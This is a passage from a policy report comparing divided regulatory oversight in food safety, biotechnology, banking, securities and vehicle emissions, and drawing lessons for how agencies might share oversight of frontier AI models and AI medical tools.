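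In both cases, the failure occurred at the receiving agency. An agency can send every report it promised and achieve nothing if the recipient does not trust or need them. FDA officials told GAO that the Department of Agriculture's assessments of foreign food safety systems would be of little use to the FDA because the assessments covered different products. The FDA might also be blamed if it skipped an inspection because of another agency's report and people then fell ill. An information-sharing clause therefore also needs to require the recipient to explain what it did with the information.

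A 2002 law offered a more direct solution by letting the FDA authorise agriculture inspectors, who were already in many of these plants every day, to inspect on its behalf. Three years later the FDA had not done so. The savings would have been modest. At the FDA's estimate of about $4,000 per inspection, visiting all 1,451 plants once would have cost around $5.8 million. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly $900 million the two agencies spent on food inspection and enforcement in 2003. The stronger reason to use the law was that an inspector who is in a plant every day can notice a problem years before the next FDA visit.

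### Eggs and the 2010 recall

The FDA is responsible for the safety of eggs in their shells. The Department of Agriculture takes over when a factory breaks them to make liquid, frozen or dried egg products. The department also monitors the health of hens and, if producers pay for it, grades shell eggs for quality. Its graders may therefore spend every working day in a packing plant examining eggs whose safety is the FDA's responsibility.

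In August 2010 two Iowa producers, Wright County Egg and Hillandale Farms, recalled about 550 million eggs after a salmonella outbreak. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention linked more than 1,900 reported illnesses to it. FDA inspectors found rodents, flies and large piles of manure at the farms. That September, the press reported that Agriculture Department graders had already noted dirty conditions at Wright County Egg's packing plants without alerting the FDA.

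The split between the agencies only partly explains the outbreak. The graders worked where the company packed eggs, while the worst conditions were in the henhouses. The FDA had also been slow to use its own powers. Its first national rule requiring large egg farms to prevent salmonella took effect on July 9, 2010, after people had begun to fall ill. Still, if the graders had been required to report filth to the FDA, its inspectors would have had a reason to visit sooner.

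### White House attention and GAO's latest view

President Obama had already tried to direct the agencies from above, creating a Food Safety Working Group in 2009 that brought together the FDA, the Department of Agriculture and others. GAO's *Federal Food Safety Oversight*, published in 2011, credited the group with making food safety a national priority and showing commitment from the top. But the group stopped meeting that year. GAO later suggested that Congress make it permanent by statute, according to the trade magazine Food Engineering. A president's attention can get agencies to cooperate quickly, but it may not outlast the crisis that prompted it.

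GAO put federal food oversight on its list of high-risk areas in 2007, and in 2017 it asked the White House for a national strategy. As of January 2025, there were no plans to write one, according to GAO's *Food Safety* (2025). Six of GAO's recommendations to agencies and five suggestions to Congress were still outstanding. GAO maintains that fragmentation causes inconsistent oversight, poor coordination and waste.

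The latest figures are poor, but they don't isolate the effect of dividing the work. The Department of Agriculture aimed for a 4 percent cut in the share of poultry samples containing the salmonella types most often linked to human illness, but the share rose by 22 percent. That department alone inspects poultry, so merging the agencies would not obviously have helped. Two large salmonella outbreaks in 2024 together caused 650 confirmed illnesses, GAO reported. One came from cucumbers, which the FDA regulates, and the other from cured meats, which the Department of Agriculture regulates.

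Researchers also can't easily tell whether a particular agreement prevents illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that there are 29 salmonella infections from food for every one that a laboratory confirms, so a small reduction in illness could go undetected.

Meanwhile, the agencies keep signing agreements. On July 9, 2026, the FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture's inspection service announced one on drug residues, pesticides and other chemicals in meat, poultry and egg products, according to Daily Intake's *USDA FSIS, FDA, and EPA Release MOU Clarifying Interagency Cooperation* (2026). They need each other in this field because the department's inspectors can find a drug residue in a carcass, but the FDA has the power to pursue a farmer who misused the drug.

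### Handing over cell-cultured meat

Cell-cultured meat is meat that companies grow from animal cells in tanks. It did not fit the old division, because the early stages resemble biotechnology and the later ones resemble meat processing. In March 2019 the FDA and the Department of Agriculture agreed to divide the process in time:

1. The FDA oversees the collection of cells from livestock or poultry, and their storage and growth.
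2. When the company harvests the cells from the tank, responsibility passes to the Department of Agriculture. The FDA gives it the information it needs to decide whether the cells can be made into food.
3. The department inspects the processing and approves the labels.

In June 2023 the department cleared the first two companies to sell cultured chicken, after the FDA reviewed how they grew the cells. A new product therefore reached customers under the agreement, without a new statute or agency.

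The harvest is a good point to change regulators because it is a physical event that both agencies can identify, and the FDA's work on that batch is largely finished by then. The department also has a strong reason to insist on getting the FDA's information, because it has to inspect the meat before the company can sell it. The company wants the hand-over to go smoothly for the same reason. None of this was true of the graders in the egg plants, who could do their job without ever calling the FDA.

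The agreement has faced little strain so far because there have been few products and no major outbreak. In 2020, GAO concluded that the agencies had not fully adopted its recommended practices for collaboration, which include keeping written agreements up to date.

### Three agencies and one genetically engineered plant

Biotechnology is a closer comparison for AI because several agencies can regulate the same product at the same time. In 1986 the Reagan White House issued the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which left existing agencies to regulate genetically engineered products under existing laws. For a maize plant that makes its own insecticide, the Department of Agriculture considers whether the plant could harm other plants, the EPA assesses the insecticide, and the FDA handles food safety.

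The framework spared Congress from creating a new agency, and companies have brought many engineered crops to market under it. But it tied each agency to categories earlier lawmakers had devised for other purposes. The Department of Agriculture relied on its power over plant pests, which covered many early engineered crops because developers had used DNA from a pest to make them. When developers found other methods, some plants fell outside that power. In 2011 the department concluded that it could not regulate a herbicide-resistant Kentucky bluegrass on this basis, although the grass could spread just as easily as one made with pest DNA.

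Another weakness appeared with StarLink, a maize variety that the EPA approved in 1998 for animal feed only, because the agency could not rule out that the plant's insecticide caused allergies in people. The approval depended on farmers and grain merchants keeping StarLink out of human food. In 2000 campaigners found traces of it in taco shells, and companies recalled about 300 products. The EPA and the FDA each had a defined role, but neither was adequately checking that StarLink was kept separate.

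Courts can also overturn one agency's rules. In 2020 the Department of Agriculture rewrote its rules to exempt plants with certain genetic changes that conventional breeding could also produce. On December 2, 2024, a federal judge in California struck down the whole rule, finding that the department had not properly justified its decisions. The department went back to its older rules, so developers who had planned around the exemptions faced a different process. The FDA and the EPA kept their powers, which shows an advantage of dividing authority, since if a central regulator lost its main rule in court, there might be nothing to replace it. But no agreement among the three agencies could have saved the department's rule, because an agreement cannot make up for one agency's failure to justify its decisions.

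### Countries that merged their food agencies

Some governments have responded to similar problems by merging agencies. GAO studied seven of them in 2005: Canada, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Most wanted to restore public confidence after food scares, make inspection more efficient, or both. Officials reported less duplication, clearer responsibilities and better targeting of risky foods. They generally thought these benefits outweighed the start-up costs, or would in time.

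None of the seven governments had formally analysed whether its merger had worked, so GAO relied largely on the opinions of the people who ran the new systems. The reforms also differed. Germany, for example, kept inspection with its states and separated risk assessment from risk management at the federal level. The study provides stronger evidence that mergers can reduce duplicate inspections than that they prevent disease.

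Mergers can also be partly reversed. Britain set up its Food Standards Agency in 2000 after the crisis over "mad cow" disease, but in 2010 ministers moved some of its responsibilities in England back to government departments, including policy on food labelling and composition where safety was not at issue. When inspectors found horsemeat in products labelled as beef in 2013, it was unclear who should lead. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, found that the 2010 changes had caused confusion.

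### A product that never leaves the first regulator

For a frontier model, the obvious counterpart to the meat harvest is the day of release. A central authority could examine the model until then and pass its findings to the regulators of banks, medicines and other fields. But a developer can keep changing a model after release, as the hypothetical Monday update shows, whereas a producer cannot change chicken that is already in a shop. An authority that stepped back on release day would miss that update. Developers also use some models extensively inside their companies before release, and may never release others, so an authority that waited for release would miss this internal use.

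Regulators at both levels would therefore have to keep watching at the same time, as the biotechnology agencies do. They would then face the same problem that arose with StarLink. A developer might tell customers not to use its model to calculate drug doses, and a model regulator might accept the restriction as a safeguard. If a software company ignored the restriction and sold a dosing tool to hospitals, the safeguard would fail unless someone checked how customers used the model. The FDA is better placed to check this than the model regulator, but only if it knows about the restriction.

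Several features of the food agreements could still be useful. Agencies could use each other's specialists to carry out examinations, as Congress allowed the FDA to do with agriculture inspectors. This would suit AI even better than food, because people who can test models are scarcer than people who can inspect a cannery. An agreement could also name the kinds of problem an agency must report, instead of promising general cooperation. A rule such as "tell the FDA the same day if you see rodents" would have made it clear to the egg graders what they had to do.

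For AI models, the FDA might agree to tell the Commerce Department's testing centre within two days when several dosing tools built on the same model begin to fail. The centre would then have ten days to test the model and send back its conclusions. A named official would settle disputes. The agreement would expire after two years unless both agencies renewed it, because a procedure written for one generation of models may not suit the next.

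After the Monday update, such an agreement could get the hospital's evidence within days to people who understand the model. The testing centre could show the results to the developer, which might well repair the fault. If the developer refused, the agreement would help little, because agencies can share only the powers they already have, and it is not clear that either the FDA or the testing centre can order a developer to repair its model.

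## Do gaps open and do firms choose their regulator? Evidence from financial regulation

American bank supervisors have long been able to order a bank to change how it lends, a kind of power that agencies may lack over AI developers. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 therefore offers evidence on two further problems: supervisors that do not use their power, and companies that can choose their supervisor.

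### Charters and fees

An American bank chooses its main supervisor by choosing a charter, the licence to operate. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), while one with a state charter answers to a state banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Until 2011, a lender that concentrated on mortgages could instead take a federal savings charter and answer to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

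Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, explains that a sound bank does not need its current supervisor's permission to leave. The OCC gets almost all of its budget from fees on the banks it supervises, and most state banking departments charge fees too. A supervisor that loses a large bank therefore loses income as well as influence, so supervisors have a reason to be lenient.

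Supervisors rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, as did about two thirds of those that switched. That comparison could mislead because a new supervisor is supposed to turn away banks in serious trouble. Rezende therefore looked at differences in fees that depended only on a bank's size. These differences affect whether a bank switches but should not otherwise affect its rating. He still found that switching improved ratings, in both directions between national and state charters. Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched were also more likely to fail.

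The new supervisors may have been trying to attract fees, or they may have known less about the banks. Either way, their ratings predicted bank failures less well. The result is less certain for the largest banks, because differences in fees matter most to small ones.

Colonial Bank, an extreme case, changed supervisors in 1997, 2003 and 2008, and failed in 2009. It left the OCC in 2008 while the OCC was preparing to lower its rating.

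Congress responded in 2010 by abolishing the OTS and making it harder for troubled banks to switch regulators. The OCC took over many of the OTS's functions in July 2011, according to the OCC's *Office of Thrift Supervision Integration; Dodd-Frank Act Implementation* (2011). Healthy banks can still choose their regulator. Mullin (2019), in *Shopping for Bank Regulators*, reports that Fifth Third Bank moved from a state to a national charter in 2019 because it operated in many states and wanted simpler supervision. That is a legitimate reason to switch, and a ban on all switching would have prevented the move.

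### Countrywide's switch in 2007

Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, announced in November 2006 that it wanted a savings charter. The OCC supervised its bank and the Federal Reserve supervised its parent company, and the new charter would put both under the OTS. Countrywide said it wanted the change because a single main regulator would leave it better placed to grow, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*. The OTS, which stood to gain the fees, approved the move, and the bank switched on March 12, 2007.

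The switch had other attractions for Countrywide. The Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006) reported that national banks had stricter guidelines than savings banks on capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. HousingWire later relayed a report that Countrywide's previous supervisors had made it record an immediate charge when it eased the terms of certain loans. When the OTS approved the switch, Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said the move aligned the company's supervision "with our strategic objectives", according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*.

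Countrywide's switch shows that a very large lender could choose its supervisor, but it is weak evidence that the choice caused the company's losses. Mortgage markets seized up about five months later, and in January 2008 Bank of America agreed to buy the company for about $4 billion. Countrywide had made many of its worst loans while the OCC and the Federal Reserve were in charge. The savings charter also did not free it from every rule, because all the federal banking agencies, including the OTS, had issued joint guidance on risky mortgages in October 2006.

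### What two agencies knew about Washington Mutual

The Washington Mutual case is better evidence because official investigators examined the files of both agencies that oversaw it. The bank was the largest institution under the OTS, with more than $300 billion in assets, and it paid 12 to 15 percent of the agency's fee income. Its failure on September 25, 2008 was the largest American bank failure up to then.

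The OTS had known about the bank's weaknesses for years. Its examiners recorded 545 findings between 2003 and 2008, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). Many concerned the same careless lending. About 90 percent of the bank's home equity loans went to borrowers who stated their income without proving it. In 2007, 14 bank employees oversaw more than 34,000 outside brokers.

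Even so, the OTS gave the bank a rating of 2, meaning fundamentally sound, every year from 2001 to 2007. It relied largely on the bank's own records to see whether managers had corrected the problems. The OTS first acted on the bank's financial safety in 2008, when it asked the board to pass a resolution promising improvements. The bank drafted the resolution. Two OTS officials objected that it required no specific corrections, but their regional director accepted it.

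The FDIC would have to pay depositors if the bank failed, so it kept its own rating, from A (low risk) to E (serious concern). The two ratings changed as follows.

| Date | OTS rating | FDIC's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | 2 | B |
| July 2004 | 2 | B/C |
| June 2007 | 2 | C |
| March 2008 | 3 | D |
| June 2008 | 3 | E |

The FDIC's rating had no effect on what the bank paid for insurance, because premiums depended mainly on the OTS rating and the bank's capital. The FDIC could send in its own examiners, but an agreement the agencies had made in 2002 required it to ask the OTS first and show that the bank posed a heightened risk or was deteriorating. The inspectors general called this logic circular, since the FDIC needed to see the bank's records to find out how risky it was. The FDIC asked every year from 2005:

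- In 2005 the OTS agreed, but kept the examiners away from an affiliate that made subprime loans, because it belonged to the parent company and not to the bank.
- In 2006 the OTS refused. About two months later it let the FDIC's one permanent examiner work at the bank while OTS staff were there.
- In 2007 it agreed, but withheld the files on home loans.
- In 2008 it agreed, but complained that nine examiners were a lot.

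The FDIC also had backup authority to punish the bank or order changes. To use it, the FDIC had to send the OTS a formal recommendation, wait 60 days and then ask its own board, whose members included the director of the OTS. It could skip the wait in an emergency, but only if the board agreed. FDIC officials decided it would be easier to persuade the OTS to lower the rating to 4. The OTS lowered it on September 18, 2008, a week before the bank failed.

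The FDIC might not have saved the bank even if the OTS had let it in. It did not dispute the rating of 2 in any year, because the loans were not yet losing much money. The inspectors general accept that it is speculative to say earlier action would have prevented the failure. The FDIC sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase at no cost to the insurance fund, although it had estimated that a liquidation might cost $41.5 billion and empty the fund.

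The FDIC's agreement with the rating also suggests that fees were not the whole explanation. The consumer advocacy paper *Neglect and Inaction*, from the Center for Responsible Lending, argues that fee-funded regulators had come to see banks as customers. A Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, blames deference to the bank's managers and a lack of support for examiners, and says conflicts of interest may also have contributed. But the FDIC did not depend on this bank's supervisory fees and still thought the rating was right. Fees may explain why the OTS was slow to force corrections, but not why both agencies underestimated the danger.

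The agencies revised their agreement in 2010 to give the FDIC easier access. Anyone drafting rules to give a second agency backup authority over AI models would face the same problem. If the agency had to show that a model was dangerous before it could see the developer's test results, it would seldom have the evidence to do so.

### AIG and its savings bank

American International Group (AIG) was an insurance company with about $1 trillion in assets. One subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller pays if a bond or loan defaults. State insurance commissioners supervised AIG's American insurers but had no authority over this business. A federal law passed in 2000 had exempted most such swaps from oversight by the securities and futures regulators.

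The OTS became responsible for the group as a whole because AIG had opened a small savings bank around the same time. Any company that owned a savings bank became a savings and loan holding company, which the OTS supervised. The arrangement also suited AIG in Europe, where rules required foreign financial groups to have a supervisor for the whole group.

By 2007 AIG had sold protection on nearly $80 billion of securities backed largely by mortgages. As the securities lost value, its customers demanded cash that AIG did not have. On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion, and the government's commitments later reached about $182 billion.

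The swaps were only partly unregulated. No agency set rules for the contracts, but the OTS could examine the subsidiary and had told European authorities that it supervised the group. Its acting director told the Senate in March 2009 that it should have made AIG stop selling the swaps before the end of 2005. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, concluded in 2011 that the OTS had failed to use its authority effectively. The agency's former director told the commission that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's liability on the swaps was.

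The OTS was thus responsible on paper for a business that its staff, experts in home loans, did not understand. AIG's insurers, which had different supervisors, also lost billions by lending out securities and investing the cash they received in mortgage bonds, so a better supervisor for the derivatives business would have removed only one of the group's problems.

The big investment banks had a choice too. From 2004 the SEC supervised five of them as whole groups, under a programme they could join or leave. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in September 2008, after two of the five, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, had collapsed. He said that voluntary regulation did not work.

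### Northern Rock and Britain's three-way memorandum

British banks had no comparable choice. Starting in 1997, a single agency, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), took over bank supervision, and it later supervised insurers and securities firms too. Under a memorandum of understanding, revised in 2006, the FSA supervised individual firms, the Bank of England watched over the stability of the financial system and could lend in an emergency, and the Treasury was responsible for legislation and public money. Officials from all three met monthly in a standing committee.

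Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, got less than a quarter of its funding from ordinary savers and borrowed most of the rest in financial markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace that borrowing. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) warned the Bank of England and the Treasury on August 14. On the evening of September 13 the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for emergency support, and the next morning savers queued to withdraw their money. The run subsided only after the government guaranteed deposits on September 17. The government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008.

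In *The Run on the Rock* (January 2008), the House of Commons Treasury Committee blamed Northern Rock's directors first, and then found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty as supervisor. Weeks before the markets froze, the FSA had approved a new way of calculating the bank's capital, and the directors had used it to justify a larger dividend. In March 2008, the FSA's internal auditors reported that the FSA had scheduled full reviews of the bank three years apart and had not given the bank a programme for reducing its risks.

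The memorandum mattered more once the crisis began. The committee criticised the three authorities for not preparing a deposit guarantee before they announced the emergency loan, and found no clear leadership among them. Each had a defined task, but a guarantee involved the Treasury's money, the Bank of England's lending and the FSA's knowledge of the firm. The committee wanted a senior official at the Bank to take charge of financial stability.

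At Northern Rock, one agency failed at work that it alone was responsible for, and then three agencies together responded slowly. Clearer leadership might have stopped the run sooner, but by August the bank already depended on markets that had closed.

### Dividing regulators by purpose

Britain replaced the FSA in April 2013 with a "twin peaks" structure, which divides regulators by their goals. The same bank answers to one agency for its soundness and to another for how it treats customers. Michael Taylor, a former regulator, had proposed the idea in 1995, and Australia had adopted a version in 1998.

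Britain's two agencies are the Prudential Regulation Authority, now part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the whole financial system and can give both regulators binding directions on certain matters.

Taylor argued that the two aims can conflict. If a bank has to compensate a million customers, the payments may weaken it, and an agency responsible for both aims may quietly sacrifice one. Separate agencies bring the conflict into the open, but somebody then has to settle it. British law lets the Prudential Regulation Authority block any FCA action that could threaten financial stability or cause a damaging failure. The law also requires the two agencies to keep a memorandum and review it every year. The 1997 memorandum had no comparable rule for settling disagreements.

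A bank cannot escape either regulator by changing its charter, which is a clear advantage over the American system. The drawback is that large firms have two sets of supervisors. A similar division for AI would make one agency responsible for preventing catastrophes and another for protecting ordinary users, and both could examine the same developer. The FRONTIER Act would create only the agency responsible for preventing catastrophes.

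### The SEC and the futures regulator

The United States still divides market regulation by product. The SEC oversees securities, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. In 1974 Congress gave the CFTC exclusive authority over futures and defined "commodity" broadly enough to cover financial products as well as crops such as wheat.

Exchanges soon invented products that both agencies claimed the right to regulate. In 1982 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC could not approve options on certain mortgage securities. The agencies' chairmen, John Shad and Philip Johnson, had meanwhile negotiated an accord under which the SEC would regulate options on securities and the CFTC would regulate futures on broad stock indexes. They also agreed to ban futures on a single company's shares, largely because they could not settle who should regulate them. Congress wrote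 the accord into law, and the ban, meant to be temporary, lasted 18 years, until 2000.

Congress then made the agencies share authority over these futures, and they signed a memorandum about it in 2004. They signed broader memoranda in 2008 and 2018. Camacho and Glicksman note that a 2012 bill would have merged the agencies, but Congress did not pass it.

The latest agreement, the SEC and CFTC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), replaces the one from 2018. The agencies promise to plan examinations together for firms registered with both, and to consult each other at the start of an investigation that may concern both. But the agreement creates no legal obligations and leaves all information sharing to each agency's "sole discretion". It has no expiry date and provides only for periodic review.

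The agencies have made some practical progress. In September 2025, before the memorandum, they held a joint roundtable, and the CFTC's staff later excused some investment advisers already registered with the SEC from registering a second time, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026). In June 2026 the two agencies jointly asked for comments on how to define products on the boundary between their jurisdictions, Newsfile (2026) reports. But better coordination does not necessarily mean stricter oversight. The memorandum commits both agencies to a "minimum effective dose" of regulation, so a company that wants its competitors regulated more strictly than this could not turn to the other agency.

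New products keep reopening the dispute. *CFTC approves Rothera’s Tesla KPI event contract* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the CFTC approved a contract on Tesla's quarterly results and classed it as a swap, while the SEC oversees competing listings. An exchange can therefore influence which agency regulates a bet on a company's results by how it designs the contract.

Cryptocurrency is a larger case. According to PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line* (2026), the Clarity Act was meant to settle which agency oversees which digital assets. On September 15, 2026, it got 49 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to proceed, CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports. The CFTC then used a provision of the 2010 financial reform law to claim some authority over direct trading in crypto,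 according to Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight*. A memorandum could not have given the CFTC that authority, because the gap was in the statutes.

### A council to look for gaps

That same 2010 law created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to find gaps of this kind. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC, the SEC and the CFTC. It has three main powers:

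- It can tell Congress about a gap and recommend a law.
- It can recommend that an existing regulator adopt stricter rules. The regulator must do so or explain within 90 days why it will not.
- By a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, it can place a large financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

The third power was a direct response to AIG. The council used it on AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential that September and MetLife in December 2014. MetLife persuaded a federal judge to overturn its designation in 2016, partly because the council had not considered what designation would cost the company. The council released GE Capital in 2016, after the company had sold much of its business. It released AIG in 2017 and Prudential, the last company still designated, in 2018.

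GE Capital's case can count as a success, because the company shrank to escape the extra supervision. The other reversals resulted more from a court ruling and a change of administration. A power that regulators can use only with the Treasury Secretary's vote will tend to weaken when a president who wants less regulation takes office.

The council's power to make recommendations has had mixed results. In August 2012 the SEC's chairman could not get a majority of commissioners to support stricter rules on money market funds, which many people treat like bank accounts. That November the council proposed to issue a formal recommendation. The SEC then took up the issue again and adopted new rules in 2014, before the council had made its recommendation final. The threat of having to explain a refusal publicly probably helped. But the rules were not strong enough, and in March 2020 the Federal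 Reserve had to support the funds again.

The council has also found gaps it could not close. In October 2022 it told Congress that no federal regulator could write comprehensive rules for direct trading in crypto assets that are not securities. Almost four years later, the Senate failed to advance the bill that would have dealt with this.

The council would have even less power over an AI developer. It can designate a company for Federal Reserve supervision only if at least 85 percent of the company's revenue or assets come from financial activities, so it could not designate an AI developer even if every large bank relied on its model. It could recommend that bank regulators set stricter rules for the banks.

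### Failures under single regulators, and what rivals caught

Divided oversight does not seem to have been the main cause of these failures. Britain and Ireland each had a single regulator in 2008, and both had to rescue their largest banks. Canada, with one main supervisor for its banks, and Australia, with twin peaks, came through without a major bank failure. How banks funded themselves and how firmly supervisors acted seem to have mattered more than the structure of regulation.

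Gaps can also open inside one agency. London Capital & Finance, a British firm, sold high-risk bonds to about 11,600 people and collapsed in January 2019 owing them about £237 million. The FCA had authorised the firm, but selling these bonds did not require authorisation. In an official investigation published in 2020, the former judge Elizabeth Gloster found that FCA staff had not looked at the business as a whole and had given too little weight to warnings about the unregulated part.

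Germany's experience with Wirecard is closer to AI. Wirecard processed payments and owned a bank, and it collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. Germany had one financial regulator for banks, insurers and markets, but the regulator classed the parent company as a technology company and applied banking supervision only to the bank. A combined agency still needs a legal definition of which companies it supervises most closely, and a company can fall outside that definition.

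Regulators have also caught problems that rival regulators missed or tolerated. The FDIC privately lowered its assessment of Washington Mutual more than three years before the OTS did. In the years before the crisis, the FDIC also resisted other agencies' plans to let large banks hold much less capital. The OCC was tougher on Colonial Bank than the bank wanted.

The economists Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found a more systematic pattern in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The two take turns examining many state banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank cannot choose its examiner. If it could, it would presumably pick the state examiners every time. Having two regulators is thus most useful when a company cannot avoid the stricter one.

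### How far a developer could choose

An American AI developer cannot pick a regulator as Countrywide did, because no agency issues charters for models. The FRONTIER Act would not create that choice, although the largest developers would select their own verifiers.

A company can already influence who regulates it by what it says a product is for. The supplier of the hypothetical dosing tool might design it so that clinicians can review the basis of its advice, and then argue that it is not a medical device. This design could improve safety or be a way to avoid the FDA, and probably only the FDA could tell which. A general-purpose developer can simply claim no medical purpose.

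In Europe, a company that sells a hiring tool may be able to change its supervisor by training the underlying model more heavily. An American developer can also affect which national authority receives reports of certain incidents by choosing where to base its legal representative. These options are narrower than a bank's choice of charter because the same AI Act applies throughout the EU.

A body funded by developers' fees could have the same incentives as the OTS even if developers had no formal right to leave. Washington Mutual paid at most 15 percent of the OTS's fee income. If a dozen developers paid equal fees, each would provide about 8 percent of the body's income, and if fees rose with size, the largest would provide much more. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be in a weaker position, because a dissatisfied client could take its fees elsewhere. Congress could reduce that risk by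 forbidding a developer to change verifiers until it corrects a serious finding, much as it did for banks in 2010.

For now, developers have the most choice of regulator through informal channels. A developer that gets an unwelcome answer from one department involved in reviewing frontier models can take its case to another, or to the White House. Banks at least had to apply to change regulators, which left a public record of when they moved and who approved it.

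## Can two agencies decide together? Evidence from environmental regulation

If neither of two departments could decide alone, a developer could not play one off against the other. American environmental law has tried two ways of sharing decisions. Two agencies can write a rule together, or one can issue a permit that the other can block. For offshore drilling, the government instead split up an agency whose duties conflicted.

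### One rule for cars under two laws

The EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gained overlapping powers over cars in different ways. In 1975, after an oil embargo, Congress ordered fuel economy standards, and the Department of Transportation gave the job of setting them to NHTSA, its road safety agency. The EPA already had power over exhaust fumes, but this extended to greenhouse gases only with the Supreme Court's 2007 decision. A limit on fuel use is nearly the same as a limit on carbon dioxide, because burning a US gallon of petrol always releases about 8,890 grams of carbon dioxide. A car that emits 250 grams per mile therefore travels roughly 35.5 miles on a gallon (8,890 ÷ 250).

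California had its own greenhouse gas standards, which thirteen other states had adopted. Carmakers feared having to design their fleets around three sets of rules. Freeman and Rossi write that the two federal agencies could easily have clashed, because their statutes differed on points neither agency could change.

| Issue | NHTSA's fuel economy law | EPA's Clean Air Act | The 2010 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
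| Company misses the standard | It may pay a fine instead | Paying a fine is not an accepted way to comply | A temporary, easier path for makers that sell few cars |
| Credit for better air conditioning | Hard to count | Allowed | The EPA counted it; NHTSA set a slightly lower target |
| Length of a standard | Five years at most | No fixed limit | Five model years, 2012 to 2016 |

The rule aimed for a national average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile by 2016, equivalent to 35.5 miles per gallon. NHTSA set its own target at 34.1 miles per gallon because it could not count improvements to air conditioning. Each company's target depended on the size of the cars it sold.

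Staff from the two agencies often met daily. They reconciled the computer models they used to predict what new technology would cost, and agreed on one set of tests and reports. They also disagreed about safety. NHTSA relied on research suggesting that strict standards would lead companies to build smaller, more dangerous cars, while the EPA preferred a study that suggested the opposite. The agencies discussed both in the published rule and concluded that the danger was smaller than NHTSA's research implied. GAO's *Vehicle Fuel Economy* (2010) found that the partnership had improved the analysis and recommended keeping it. GAO finished its review before the rule was final, so it assessed the agencies' process and not the rule's results.

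The White House had already settled the hardest question, how strict the standards should be. President Obama announced the target in May 2009, months before the agencies proposed the rule, which they finished on April 1, 2010. The announcement reflected an agreement with California and the carmakers that ICCT's *U.S. Light-Duty Vehicle GHG and CAFE Standards* (2010) called "groundbreaking." California would treat cars that met the federal standards as meeting its own, and the companies promised not to sue. General Motors and Chrysler depended on federal rescue money that spring, so they were in a poor position to refuse.

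The car rule therefore shows what two agencies can do together once someone above them has set the goal. Freeman and Rossi think agencies can work together without strong central direction if both expect to gain, but that someone must be designated to settle serious conflicts.

### What happened to the car rule

In May 2010 Obama asked for a second joint rule, which the agencies issued in 2012 for model years 2017 and beyond. NHTSA could set binding standards only up to 2021 because of its five-year limit, while the EPA's standards ran to 2025.

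The Trump administration replaced these standards in 2020 with the SAFE Vehicles Rule, which cut the required improvement from about 5 percent a year to 1.5 percent. Both agencies issued the rule, but the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Concerns About the Process Used for the SAFE Vehicles Rule* (2021) found that their technical staff had not collaborated on the final version and that the EPA had skipped major steps in its own procedure for writing rules. The EPA's engineers were no longer checking NHTSA's work, which had been much of the point of writing the rules together. The bargain with California had also collapsed. CEI's *EPA Inspector General Releases Report on Trump Auto Rule Process Concerns* explains that the rule's first part, from 2019, rejected the state's carbon dioxide standards as unlawful under the fuel economy law.

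Under President Biden both agencies tightened their standards again, but in separate rules. On February 12, 2026, the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*, the EPA concluded that the law gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) disagree, arguing in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the EPA misapplied Supreme Court precedent. They add that the agency dropped its openly scientific argument but still relied on the scientific conclusion that emissions from new vehicles are too small to matter. Jones Day's *EPA Finalizes Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* reports that California and other states announced court challenges.

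EPA now says it has no power to regulate greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles. NHTSA still has a legal duty to set fuel economy standards, but in July 2025 Congress reduced the fine for missing them to zero.

The agencies' cooperation lasted only as long as the political support for it. Having two statutes still provided some protection, because the EPA's repeal could not change the fuel economy law and only Congress could remove the fines. The changes of direction also hurt companies. Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* points to the uncertainty for manufacturers that had invested heavily since 2009 to meet the greenhouse gas limits.

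### A joint rule for a model and a medical tool

A central AI authority and the FDA could write a joint rule on testing models that suggest drug doses. The authority would oversee the developer's part of the testing, and the FDA would oversee the part done by the maker of the hospital tool. A single rule could keep the agencies from requiring incompatible tests, or from each assuming that the other had checked how the model handles long records.

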